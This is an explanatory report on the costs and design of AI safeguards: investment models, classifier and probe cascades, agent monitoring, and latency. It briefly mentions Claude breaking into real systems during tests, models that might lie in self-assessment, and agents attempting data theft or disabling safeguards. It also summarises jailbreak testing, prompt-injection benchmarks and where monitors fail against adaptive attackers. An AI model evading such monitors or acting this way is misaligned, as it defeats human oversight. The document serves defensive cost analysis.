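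Lelarge shows that if an extra dollar always removes more risk from a more vulnerable system, the best budget never falls as vulnerability rises. A company therefore needs to know how much risk its spending would remove from each system. Ranking systems by how easily testers break in doesn't measure this.

### Curves that break the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every curve that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not. He started with a curve on which a fixed sum, b, buys complete security:

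S(z, v) = v × (1 – z/b)^n, falling to zero when z reaches b

Each dollar still removes less risk than the one before. But as spending approaches b, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, so the curve is not log-convex. With n just above 2, the best budget can be almost half of the expected loss. If complete security costs Fernhill $2 million, for example, its best budget is close to $1 million, which cuts the chance of an incident to about 10 percent. Willemson then showed how to redraw the end of the curve so that the risk never quite reaches zero, as Gordon and Loeb require, without changing the best budget.

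Willemson could also bring n close to 1, and push the best budget towards 100 percent of the expected loss, by dropping one technical smoothness condition. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a paper on putting the model into practice, the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

These counterexamples are less serious in dollars than in percentages. In the $1 million example, Fernhill's total cost is about $1.5 million, and staying under the 37 percent ceiling would add only about $35,000. When the best budget is nearly the whole expected loss, the company gains almost nothing by spending it.

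Kjell Hausken's objection has larger practical consequences. According to Krutilla and colleagues, he replaced the original curves with others, including some on which extra spending becomes more effective instead of less. On an S-shaped curve, the first dollars reduce risk a little, the next ones reduce it a lot, and the last ones a little again. The best budget can then jump from zero to a large sum after a small change in vulnerability, and it can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. Willemson points out that these curves depart much further from the original assumptions than his own do, but a company has no reason to expect its risks to fit those assumptions.

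In a later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson argues that the model also needs a condition on how the remaining risk depends on the starting vulnerability. It would be odd if, with equal spending, a system that started out weaker than another ended up safer.

Measurements are needed to tell which curve is realistic. Willemson says there is no reason to assume that any of Gordon and Loeb's curves matches a real case, and the same objection applies to his own. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) reports that tests in several settings have at least partly confirmed the model, but those tests predate today's AI safeguards.

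### Safeguards that do not fit the assumptions

Some AI safeguards suit the Gordon–Loeb model well. Fernhill can buy human review by the hour, choose how much of its traffic to send to an expensive monitor, and add a week of testing. Reviewers check the most suspicious cases first, so each extra hour of review probably prevents less harm than the one before.

Building a classifier is different because a partly built one gives no protection. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security and can add to it without a new fixed cost. If Fernhill must first pay $500,000 for development before its $347,000 budget takes effect, it spends $847,000, or 42 percent of its expected loss. Including the remaining expected loss, its total cost is $1.29 million, still well below the $2 million it expects to lose with no safeguards. Fernhill should therefore exceed the model's ceiling. If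 development cost $1.3 million, the total would be more than $2 million, and Fernhill should spend nothing.

The stopping rule doesn't help with a safeguard that a company must buy whole or not at all. The company has to compare the total cost with the total loss prevented, as Fernhill did with its agent monitor. A $1.5 million system that cuts the chance of an incident from 40 percent to 2 percent prevents $1.9 million of expected loss. It is worth buying even though it costs 75 percent of Fernhill's expected loss, unless a cheaper system prevents nearly as much.

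Spending on safeguards can have the increasing returns that Hausken describes when attackers share working methods. Suppose attackers share ten ways past Fernhill's filter, and each costs $100,000 to close. Closing nine may achieve almost nothing, because everyone moves to the tenth. Closing all ten costs $1 million and cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 40 percent to 4 percent. Fernhill's expected loss is then $200,000, for a total of $1.2 million. If it kept to the 37 percent ceiling, it would close seven, waste $700,000 and still expect to lose $2 million.

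This is a strong argument for covering all ten methods, but only if the list is complete. If attackers find an eleventh, the last $100,000 achieves as little as the first. In that case, Fernhill should prefer a safeguard that works without knowing the method in advance, such as a limit on what the agent can do.

Filters that miss the same attacks break Lelarge's assumption that protections work independently, but the ceiling still holds because the overlap makes later purchases less effective. However, Fernhill would overestimate its protection if it tested each such filter alone and multiplied the results. If the chance of an incident is 40 percent and each of two filters halves it alone, multiplying predicts that both together cut it to 10 percent. If they catch exactly the same attacks, it only falls to 20 percent.

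The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, but an AI company can reduce that number by closing abusive accounts. Other safeguards, such as a cap on how much money an agent can send, reduce the cost of an incident instead of its probability. Fernhill can handle both cases by treating S(z, v) × L as a single quantity, its expected loss after spending z, and applying the same stopping rule however the safeguard lowers it.

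### Attacks that come in clusters

The original model covers one period, so it can't help a company decide when to spend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets spending vary through the year while attacks arrive in bursts. Cyberattacks often cluster after someone discovers a weakness, and attacks on an AI system might cluster in the same way after someone publishes a jailbreak.

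In the main example, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack raises that rate by nine, and the increase fades over a few weeks, so there are about 60 attacks a year on average. Without new protection, 65 percent succeed and each success costs $10,000, for an expected loss of about $395,000. The best adaptive plan, which raises spending when attacks become more frequent, reduces this to about $142,000.

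For a company that starts with little protection, the adaptive plan yields up to 15 percent more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. The advantage falls to under 3 percent for a company that already has good protection.

Callegaro and colleagues also tested plans that ignore clustering. If the planner knows the average number of attacks, the adaptive plan is less than 1 percent better than a plan of this kind. The simpler plan can vary spending over the year but does not react to attacks, so most of the 15 percent seems to come from better timing in general, such as building protection early. If the planner instead assumes the starting rate of 27 attacks and misses the extra attacks from clustering, the adaptive plan is about 8 to 11 percent better for a company with no initial protection.

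For Fernhill, this suggests working out the average properly before paying for a system that adjusts spending every week. But the model assumes that the cost of a breach does not depend on how many others happen at the same time, and that the company cares only about average losses. If a burst of attacks overwhelmed Fernhill's staff, reacting quickly would be worth more than calculated here.

Protection can also outlast the year in which a company pays for it. Krutilla and colleagues treat it as an asset that gradually wears out, whereas in the one-period model it in effect loses all its value after each period. Suppose Fernhill's protection loses 40 percent of its value a year and the money tied up in it could earn 10 percent elsewhere. With the same power curve as before, Fernhill should hold $532,000 worth of protection, at a yearly cost of $266,000. That is less than the $347,000 a year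 in the original calculation, and the chance of an incident would be lower, at 6.3 percent instead of 8.9. This applies to spending on development and training data, but not to the computing a classifier uses on each request, which is used up by that request.

### The deployment paradox

Gordon and Loeb take a company's exposure as given, but a company that uses AI also chooses how widely to use it and what the AI can access. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models both choices together and finds that a company may respond to a better AI by deploying it less, which Choi calls the deployment paradox.

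In the model, the company chooses its breadth of deployment, D, and its security spending, s. The AI's capability is C, the company's readiness to use it well is R, and H measures how harmful a breach would be:

profit = (C + R) × D – D²/2 – [D / (D + s)] × (H × D × C) – s

The first term is the gain from using AI, and D²/2 is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction in square brackets is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. H × D × C is the damage from a breach, which grows with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems access to more data and more authority to act.

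For any level of deployment, the company sets its security spending by the same last-dollar rule as in the Gordon–Loeb model. If H × C is above 1, this gives s = D × (√(HC) – 1). Putting that back into the profit formula and choosing the best deployment gives

D = C + R + 1 – 2√(HC)

A more capable AI raises C, which favours wider use, but also raises the security burden, 2√(HC). While C is smaller than H, the burden grows faster than C, so the best level of deployment falls. The following values, in the model's units, are for a company with H = 2 and R = 2.

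| Capability | Best deployment | Security spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.40 |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the company cuts its deployment by a third and loses more than half its profit, even though it spends more on security. It would do better to keep the old model. Choi calls this a "sandboxing trap", and the trap persists after deployment starts to rise again. At a capability of 3 the company is still worse off than with the old model, but at 5 it is better off.

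Choi bases H on IBM's breach costs by industry, with the global average set to 1, which gives 2 for healthcare and 0.71 for retail. The paradox can occur only when H is above 1, so in retail a better AI always leads to wider use. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured how companies' deployment responds to capability in this way.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that access grows with capability. Choi cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This is good evidence that organisations grant access carelessly, but, as Choi acknowledges, it doesn't show that more capable agents get more access. If a company gives each agent only the access its task requires, however capable the agent is, the paradox disappears. Choi also considers a company in isolation, but competition could push it to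 adopt the new model anyway.

In this model, access controls let the company safely give more work to the AI, a benefit that the Gordon–Loeb calculation leaves out. At a capability of 2, lowering H from 2 to 1 raises the best deployment from 1.00 to 2.17 and profit, before the cost of the controls, from 0.50 to 2.36. Much of that gain comes from the added work. If Fernhill counts only the losses that the controls prevent, it will set their budget too low.

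## Reducing the computing cost of safeguards

How much protection Fernhill gets for its money also depends on how it designs its safeguards. The most obvious design is to have a second language model read every request and answer and decide whether the exchange is harmful. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter. A second model as large as the first, reading the same tokens, does about as much arithmetic again, so checking everything with a comparable model can double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues warn. The real increase may be smaller because the second model mostly reads. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

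Doubling the bill would cost Fernhill another $5 million a year, two and a half times its total expected loss. A checker a tenth of the size would cost roughly a tenth as much, but smaller models tend to miss more. Developers have saved more by using the expensive checker rarely and by reusing work the guarded model has already done.

### Checking in two stages

In a cascade, a cheap first stage checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive second stage. The average cost is

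cost per exchange = first-stage cost + (share escalated × second-stage cost)

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If the second stage uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second stage on every exchange would use. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of the cascade's compute.

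The first stage can be crude because a harmless question it flags gets a second check instead of a refusal. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious because the second stage never checks it. If the first stage escalates 90 percent of harmful exchanges and the second detects 90 percent of those, the cascade catches only 81 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first stage to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples from earlier tests.

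A first stage doesn't have to be a language model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier review of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because its selection method left out the set that contained it.

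By the cost formula, the first stage accounts for 77 percent of the cost of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, so it offers the most room for further savings. Halving the share they escalate would reduce the total cost by only about 12 percent.

### Probes

A probe can screen exchanges as a first stage while adding very little computation. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The developer finds the weights by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the weighted sum.

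Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, a Google model that comes in several sizes. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues train probes to score an answer while the model is still writing it. A single odd word can produce a high score, so they average the scores over 16 tokens during training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. To keep the probe from learning to flag those sentences, they give most weight to the tokens it scores as most likely to be harmful. Probes trained with neither technique let the most attacks through.

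On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4 percent of harmful answers. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, but this matters less in a first stage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found that probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the guarded model's size. Retraining just the guarded model's last layer did even better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

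Probes also make different mistakes from separate classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than a second, smaller classifier's did, which makes the probe a better complement to the Haiku classifier. In their final system, the probe checks every exchange and the Haiku classifier checks only those the probe escalates. The system then averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges. Because the probe adds almost no computation, the system needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation required to run the Haiku classifier on everything.

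Google's probes for Gemini look for requests that would help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Their cascade treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a low threshold and as harmful if it is above a high one. Only requests in between go to a larger classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that about 2 percent of requests went to Flash. Sending 8 percent would cost about a twelfth as much as sending everything. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

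Probes trained on short requests did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a whole document, one harmful paragraph among thousands of harmless words may barely change the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead. Training on long requests worked about as well but was more than ten times as expensive.

### Whether cheaper systems protect as well

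According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's first classifiers were hard to use widely partly because of the 23.7 percent overhead the company reported in early 2025. In January 2026, they compared four later designs. The last-generation system checks requests and answers separately. The exchange classifier checks them together, using a larger model to read the answers. The other two are the cascade of two classifiers and the final system with a probe.

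| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
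| Probe cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if the method worked on more than five of the questions. The method worked on a question if the answer scored at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model with no safeguards. The refusals in the last column include correct ones.

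The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the last-generation system, and testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often. The two-classifier cascade kept that lower rate while using less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. Most of the saving came from building the second stage from a newer model and running it more efficiently, which cut compute to a third of the exchange classifier's. The cascade then reduced it by a further factor of 1.8.

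The evidence that the probe cascade is also the safest is weaker, because testers found so few weaknesses. If it were no better than the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 independent attempts would turn up one weakness or none about half the time. Even at the last-generation system's rate, this would happen about 12 percent of the time. The guarded models also differed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. The questions and the rewards for testers had also changed by the time they tested the two-classifier cascade. Outside that reward programme, experts using automated tools and a great deal of effort found methods that worked against this cascade across all the questions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that computing costs can fall sharply without an obvious loss of protection, but poor evidence of how many weaknesses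 remain.

Google's results are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who keep changing their approach until something works. The tests set different standards, so this is consistent with Anthropic's findings. An attacker beats Google's monitor by getting one harmful request past it, while Anthropic's testers needed one method that worked on most of eight questions. Requests for help with cyberattacks also look much more like ordinary work than requests for help with nerve agents do. If Fernhill tests a probe only on a fixed set of old attacks, it will probably overestimate how much risk the probe removes.

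### Reusing the conversation in memory

While a model works on a conversation, the system stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache so that the model does not have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. A separate monitor without its own cache has to read the whole conversation from the beginning each time it checks. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens at each step and the monitor checks after every step. The monitor reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100 steps, which is about 92 times as many tokens for a task ten times as long.

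Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment method, in which Claude judges its own conversations, avoids this by reusing the cache. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) that the method adds less than 2 percent to the computing on real traffic. For Fernhill, that is at most $100,000 a year.

The quality of the assessment depends on the model. Ifeng reports that in a comparison of four model sizes, the smallest caught only about 16 percent of harmful conversations and the largest caught 96 percent, with false alarms on 1 percent of harmless ones. A deployer that uses a small model to save money may therefore find self-assessment nearly useless. The model learns to make these assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it can miss the same harms that model misses. A model that deceived its users might also lie in its assessment.

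Self-assessment is also much weaker when used to block answers. It reduced attackers' success only from 79 to 54 percent, because attackers who are blocked know immediately that they need to try something else. Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its staff. In one case, this led to a single customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

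Grouping flags by account also makes human review much cheaper. Suppose each Fernhill account has 20 conversations a day, and staff review an account only after it gets three flags in one day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a harmless account reaches three flags on about one day in a thousand. Staff would then do about 50,000 account reviews a year instead of checking ten million separate false alarms. At nine minutes each, the reviews would take 7,500 hours, which four or five people could handle. The real figure would be higher because false alarms are not independent. Someone who teaches network security, for example, might set off several every day.

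### Why the percentages are hard to compare

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its agents adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. This is much higher than the figures for the newest filters, although OpenAI also uses a cascade. Probes read the activations for every token the model writes and escalate suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any reasoning they can read and the full record of what it did for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the probes use almost no compute, nearly all of the 20 percent must come from the investigators.

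OpenAI's monitoring covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all tool use by the more capable Astra. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20 percent figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure does not estimate how much monitoring adds to the price of a ChatGPT answer, and the computing overhead varies widely between tasks even within OpenAI's research.

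Published figures also use different baselines:

| Safeguard | Reported cost | Percentage of what | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early-2025 classifiers | 23.7% | Running the guarded model | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic's probe cascade | 3.5% | Running its last-generation classifiers | The same |
| Google's probe cascade | About 2% | Running the larger classifier on every request | Help with cyberattacks |
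| Anthropic's self-assessment | Under 2% | Running the guarded model | Many kinds of misuse |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | About 20% | The inference that it monitors | Dangerous actions by agents |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the last-generation classifiers' cost, while OpenAI's 20 percent is a share of a model's cost, so the two are not directly comparable. If those classifiers still cost 23.7 percent of running the model, the probe cascade costs 3.5 percent of that, or 0.8 percent of the model's cost. This fits Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent. The 0.8 percent is an estimate, because the last-generation system in the 2026 comparison may not have had exactly the same overhead as the early 2025 system.

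Even with the same baseline, the percentage a safeguard adds to costs depends on the price of the model it guards. A classifier that costs a tenth of a cent per request adds 20 percent to the cost of Fernhill's half-cent requests, but would add only 2 percent if the model cost five cents per request.

A monitor's computing overhead also depends on the length of the conversation and the use of the cache. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) measures the overhead of a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each step. To compare models fairly, it assumes that the agent writes 256 tokens per step. The overhead rises as the conversation grows, so the paper reports the median over all steps. It treats the result as an upper bound, because a monitor built into the agent could reuse the agent's activations and compute only a weighted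 sum.

A cascade's cost also depends on what its users send. Nearly all of the cost of a probe cascade comes from the second stage, so the total would almost quadruple if a wave of suspicious requests raised the escalated share from 5.5 to 20 percent. A company that tests a cascade in a month with few suspicious requests should budget for months with more.

### How price decides adoption

Fernhill can roughly estimate the cost of each of Anthropic's designs by multiplying the 23.7 percent by that design's relative cost in the 2026 comparison. The last column shows what share of Fernhill's $2 million expected loss each design would have to prevent to cover its computing bill.

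| Design | Overhead | Cost per year | Expected loss it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 23.7% | $1,185,000 | 59% |
| Exchange classifier | 35.6% | $1,778,000 | 89% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 6.6% | $329,000 | 16% |
| Probe cascade | 0.8% | $41,000 | 2% |

The last-generation system would have to cut the chance of an incident by 59 percent, from 40 percent to about 16 percent, while the probe cascade would have to cut it by only 2 percent, to about 39 percent.

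These tests are generous, because a classifier for harmful requests does little to prevent most data leaks or agents' mistakes. Harmful answers and misuse account for $400,000 of Fernhill's expected loss. Suppose each of the three systems would prevent half of that, or $200,000 a year, so that they differ only in cost. Fernhill would then have a net loss of $985,000 a year with the last-generation system and $129,000 with the two-classifier cascade, but a net gain of $159,000 with the probe cascade.

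A company can also spend less by monitoring only some of its traffic. If Fernhill monitored all its traffic at a 20 percent overhead, it would pay $1 million a year, as much as it expects to lose from agent incidents. If agents used a tenth of its computing and Fernhill monitored only them, it would pay $100,000 a year, and the monitoring would have to prevent 10 percent of those losses to cover its cost.

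Developers' behaviour fits this pattern. Before August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the research it considered most dangerous, not all training and inference with tools. Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic runs self-assessment on live traffic. OpenAI later accepted a 20 percent overhead, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra could be dangerous. A company will accept a large overhead if it thinks the expected loss without the safeguard is large enough.

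### Fixed costs and scale

As the computing cost of a safeguard falls, building and testing it account for a larger share of the total cost. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours of test attacks on Anthropic's probe cascade would have cost about $174,000, more than four times what Fernhill would pay each year to run the system. For a developer that spends $500 million a year on inference, the same testing would cost less than 0.04% of that annual spending.

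The best design depends on a company's size. For example, a simple classifier might cost $100,000 a year to maintain and add 20 percent to the computing bill, while a probe cascade might cost $500,000 a year and add 1 percent.

| Yearly inference bill | Simple classifier | Probe cascade |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $200,000 | $505,000 |
| $5 million (Fernhill) | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
| $500 million | $100.1 million | $5.5 million |

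The cascade becomes cheaper than the simple classifier once the inference bill passes about $2.1 million. At Fernhill, the cascade would pay for itself if it prevented 28 percent of the expected loss. A company with a tenth of Fernhill's size and expected loss should buy neither safeguard. The simple classifier would cost $200,000, as much as the company's entire expected loss.

A small deployer that rents a closed model over the internet cannot build a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations. It could build one for a model with downloadable weights, but it would need staff to train and test it. A probe also works for only one model, because activations mean different things in different models. A separate classifier can guard several models, so a deployer that often switches between them may prefer to pay for the extra computing.

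Buying a ready-made filter would spread the fixed costs over many customers, but a higher price doesn't reliably mean a better filter. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* tested specialised filters on the market and found that some caught almost none of the harmful questions, even when the user asked them directly. Asking a general-purpose language model whether a question was harmful worked much better. The tests included older models such as Claude 3.7, so today's filters may do better.

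Using a general-purpose model to check traffic takes almost no development, but it brings back the high computing cost. For the company a tenth of Fernhill's size, checking all traffic with a comparable model could cost $500,000 a year. Checking only the riskiest tenth would cost about $50,000, a quarter of the company's expected loss. If the developer already includes a good classifier in the price of the model, the company may not need even this limited check.

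## Delay and wrongful refusals

A safeguard that uses almost no computing can still lose Fernhill business by making users wait or by refusing harmless requests.

### Where a check runs

The delay a check causes depends on when it runs and how long it takes. Suppose Fernhill's model takes 600 milliseconds to produce the first word of an answer, and a classifier takes 150 milliseconds to check the request. If the classifier runs first, the user waits 750 milliseconds. If both start together and the system holds the answer until the check finishes, the user waits 600 milliseconds, because the check finishes before the first word is ready.

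When the checks run in parallel with the model, the model starts work on harmful requests too. In a chat, this wastes a little computing. With an agent, it can do damage. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns developers that the agent may already have used its tools by the time the check flags the request. For example, it may already have sent an email.

Checking the answer can interfere with streaming, in which a chatbot shows each word as the model writes it. At 25 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to write. If Fernhill holds back the whole answer until a classifier has read it, the user sees nothing for almost 21 seconds. If it releases the answer in blocks of 50 tokens, the first block appears after 2.75 seconds: 0.6 for the model to start, 2 to write the block and 0.15 to check it. Later blocks add no delay, because the classifier checks each one while the model writes the next.

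AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* states that, by default, filters from Amazon's cloud business check text before users see it. Customers can instead choose to show the text immediately and check it in the background, but users may then see some harmful text before the filter cuts off the rest.

| What the classifier checks | First words appear after | Harm it can still stop |
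|---|---|---|
| The request, before the model starts | 0.75 s | Any harm it can recognise from the request |
| The request, while the model starts | 0.60 s | The same in a chat, but an agent may already have acted |
| The whole answer, before release | 20.75 s | Any harm it can recognise in the answer |
| The answer in blocks, before releasing each | 2.75 s | Everything from the first flagged block onwards |
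| The answer, while the user reads it | 0.60 s | Only the text that follows the flagged part |
| The conversation, after it ends | 0.60 s | Only later harm, for example by closing the account |

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends holding back the full answer until the check finishes where safety matters most, and streaming it during the check where the risk is low and speed is important. The choice also depends on how quickly an answer becomes harmful. The first fifty tokens of a long set of instructions for making a weapon are probably of little use to anyone, so a check that runs during streaming can still prevent most of the harm. The same check may be too late to stop a leaked password, which takes only a few tokens.

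### What waiting costs

The older evidence comes from search engines. *Speed Matters* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google slowed its results page by 100 to 400 milliseconds, and users made 0.2 to 0.6 percent fewer searches. The drop grew over time, from 0.44 percent in the first three weeks of a 400-millisecond delay to 0.76 percent in the next three. Those users still made 0.21 percent fewer searches during the five weeks after Google removed the delay.

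Chatbot users are used to longer waits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Because hard questions get long, slow answers, they measured how slow each answer was for its model and length, and used days when the model's provider was busy to separate the effect of waiting from that of the content. Doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the rest, where waits were typically 10 to 40 seconds, doubling the wait made almost no difference.

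Among 4.4 million ordinary ChatGPT replies, which typically took 6 seconds, most of the drop instead came between the fastest tenth and the next tenth. A short delay may therefore matter more in a product that is already fast. Neither result measures lost business directly, because some people stop asking once they have what they need.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 240 people did writing and advice tasks with a chatbot whose first word arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Because the participants had set tasks to finish, the experiment could not show whether slow answers would send them to a competitor. People seem less patient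 in conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made people less engaged with a virtual character and less willing to talk to it again.

Suppose Fernhill earns $10 million a year and its income falls in proportion to use. If its users reacted to delay as Google's did in the later weeks, running the 150-millisecond check before the model would lose Fernhill about $27,000 a year, two thirds of what it would pay for the computing in a probe cascade. If they reacted like the visitors to compar:IA, the loss would be close to zero. Running the check in parallel with the model avoids the delay.

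Holding back an answer until it is complete may also make it seem worse. For some repeated questions, compar:IA showed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming a new one. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57 percent of decisive votes when streamed and 29 percent when it appeared at once, and that voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Fernhill could release a checked answer at reading pace, but the user would then wait even longer for the full answer.

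### How delay builds up in agents

An agent that pauses for a check before each of 50 steps incurs the delay 50 times.

*AgentWall* (2026) tests fixed rules, such as a ban on reading files that hold passwords. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a language model that decides whether an agent should go ahead, ask the user or refuse, and compares it with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that only labels each step safe or unsafe. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a system that reviews an agent's plan at each step and, if necessary, has the agent revise it.

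| Check before each step | Added per step | Added over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (*AgentWall*) | 0.0002 s | 0.01 s |
| Small classifier (Llama Guard 3) | 0.15 s | 7.5 s |
| Language model that gives reasons (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 1.57 s | 79 s |
| Review and revision of the plan (*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*) | 5.10 s | 255 s |

These figures come from different agents and hardware, but side-by-side tests show the same order from fastest to slowest. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents in simulated physical surroundings, rules alone added almost no time per task. Small trained classifiers added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and systems that relied on a large language model added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports 0.69 seconds per task for a small detector and 24.34 seconds for a language model that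 audits and rewrites material.

*SARC* (2026) argues against using a second language model to approve actions, partly because the extra call doubles each step's latency. Measured increases have been both smaller and larger. The language model in *SAFETY SENTRY* added 42 percent to the agent's own time, while reviewing and revising plans made each step almost four times as long.

A faster check can protect better than a slower one. *ToolFence* (2026) turns the user's request into fixed rules about which tools the agent may use, with which recipients and how often. It consults a language model only when the agent proposes an action the rules do not cover. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data and memory, *ToolFence* cut the attackers' success rate from 45.4 to 5.1 percent and made tasks take 1.8 times as long. Having a language model judge every action made tasks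 take 3.6 times as long and let 7.0 percent of attacks succeed. Much of *ToolFence*'s protection came from checking details such as the recipient of a payment, and without those checks 24 percent of attacks succeeded.

Strict isolation can slow an agent down and keep it from completing harmless tasks. CaMeL, for example, separates the user's instructions from the data the agent reads, so that text on a web page cannot redirect the agent. On one benchmark in *ToolFence*, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 43 percent of harmless tasks, down from 66 percent without protection. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and another isolation system took 10 to 100 times as long as an unprotected agent.

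A defence that makes an agent faster may also make it complete fewer tasks. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent protected by a filter that removes unneeded tools finished in less than 85 percent of the usual time, while an agent protected by another defence, Task Shield, took up to three times as long as it did with no defence. But in *ToolFence*'s tests, a filter of the same kind cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 66 to 48 percent. An agent that cannot do a task may stop sooner, so deployers should measure completed tasks as well as latency.

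Most of the delay from safeguards falls on harmless tasks, because most tasks are harmless. *AgentSentry* (2026) looks for signs that something the agent has read is steering its actions. It has to run this check even when nothing is wrong, and harmless tasks took 38 seconds instead of 17 as a result.

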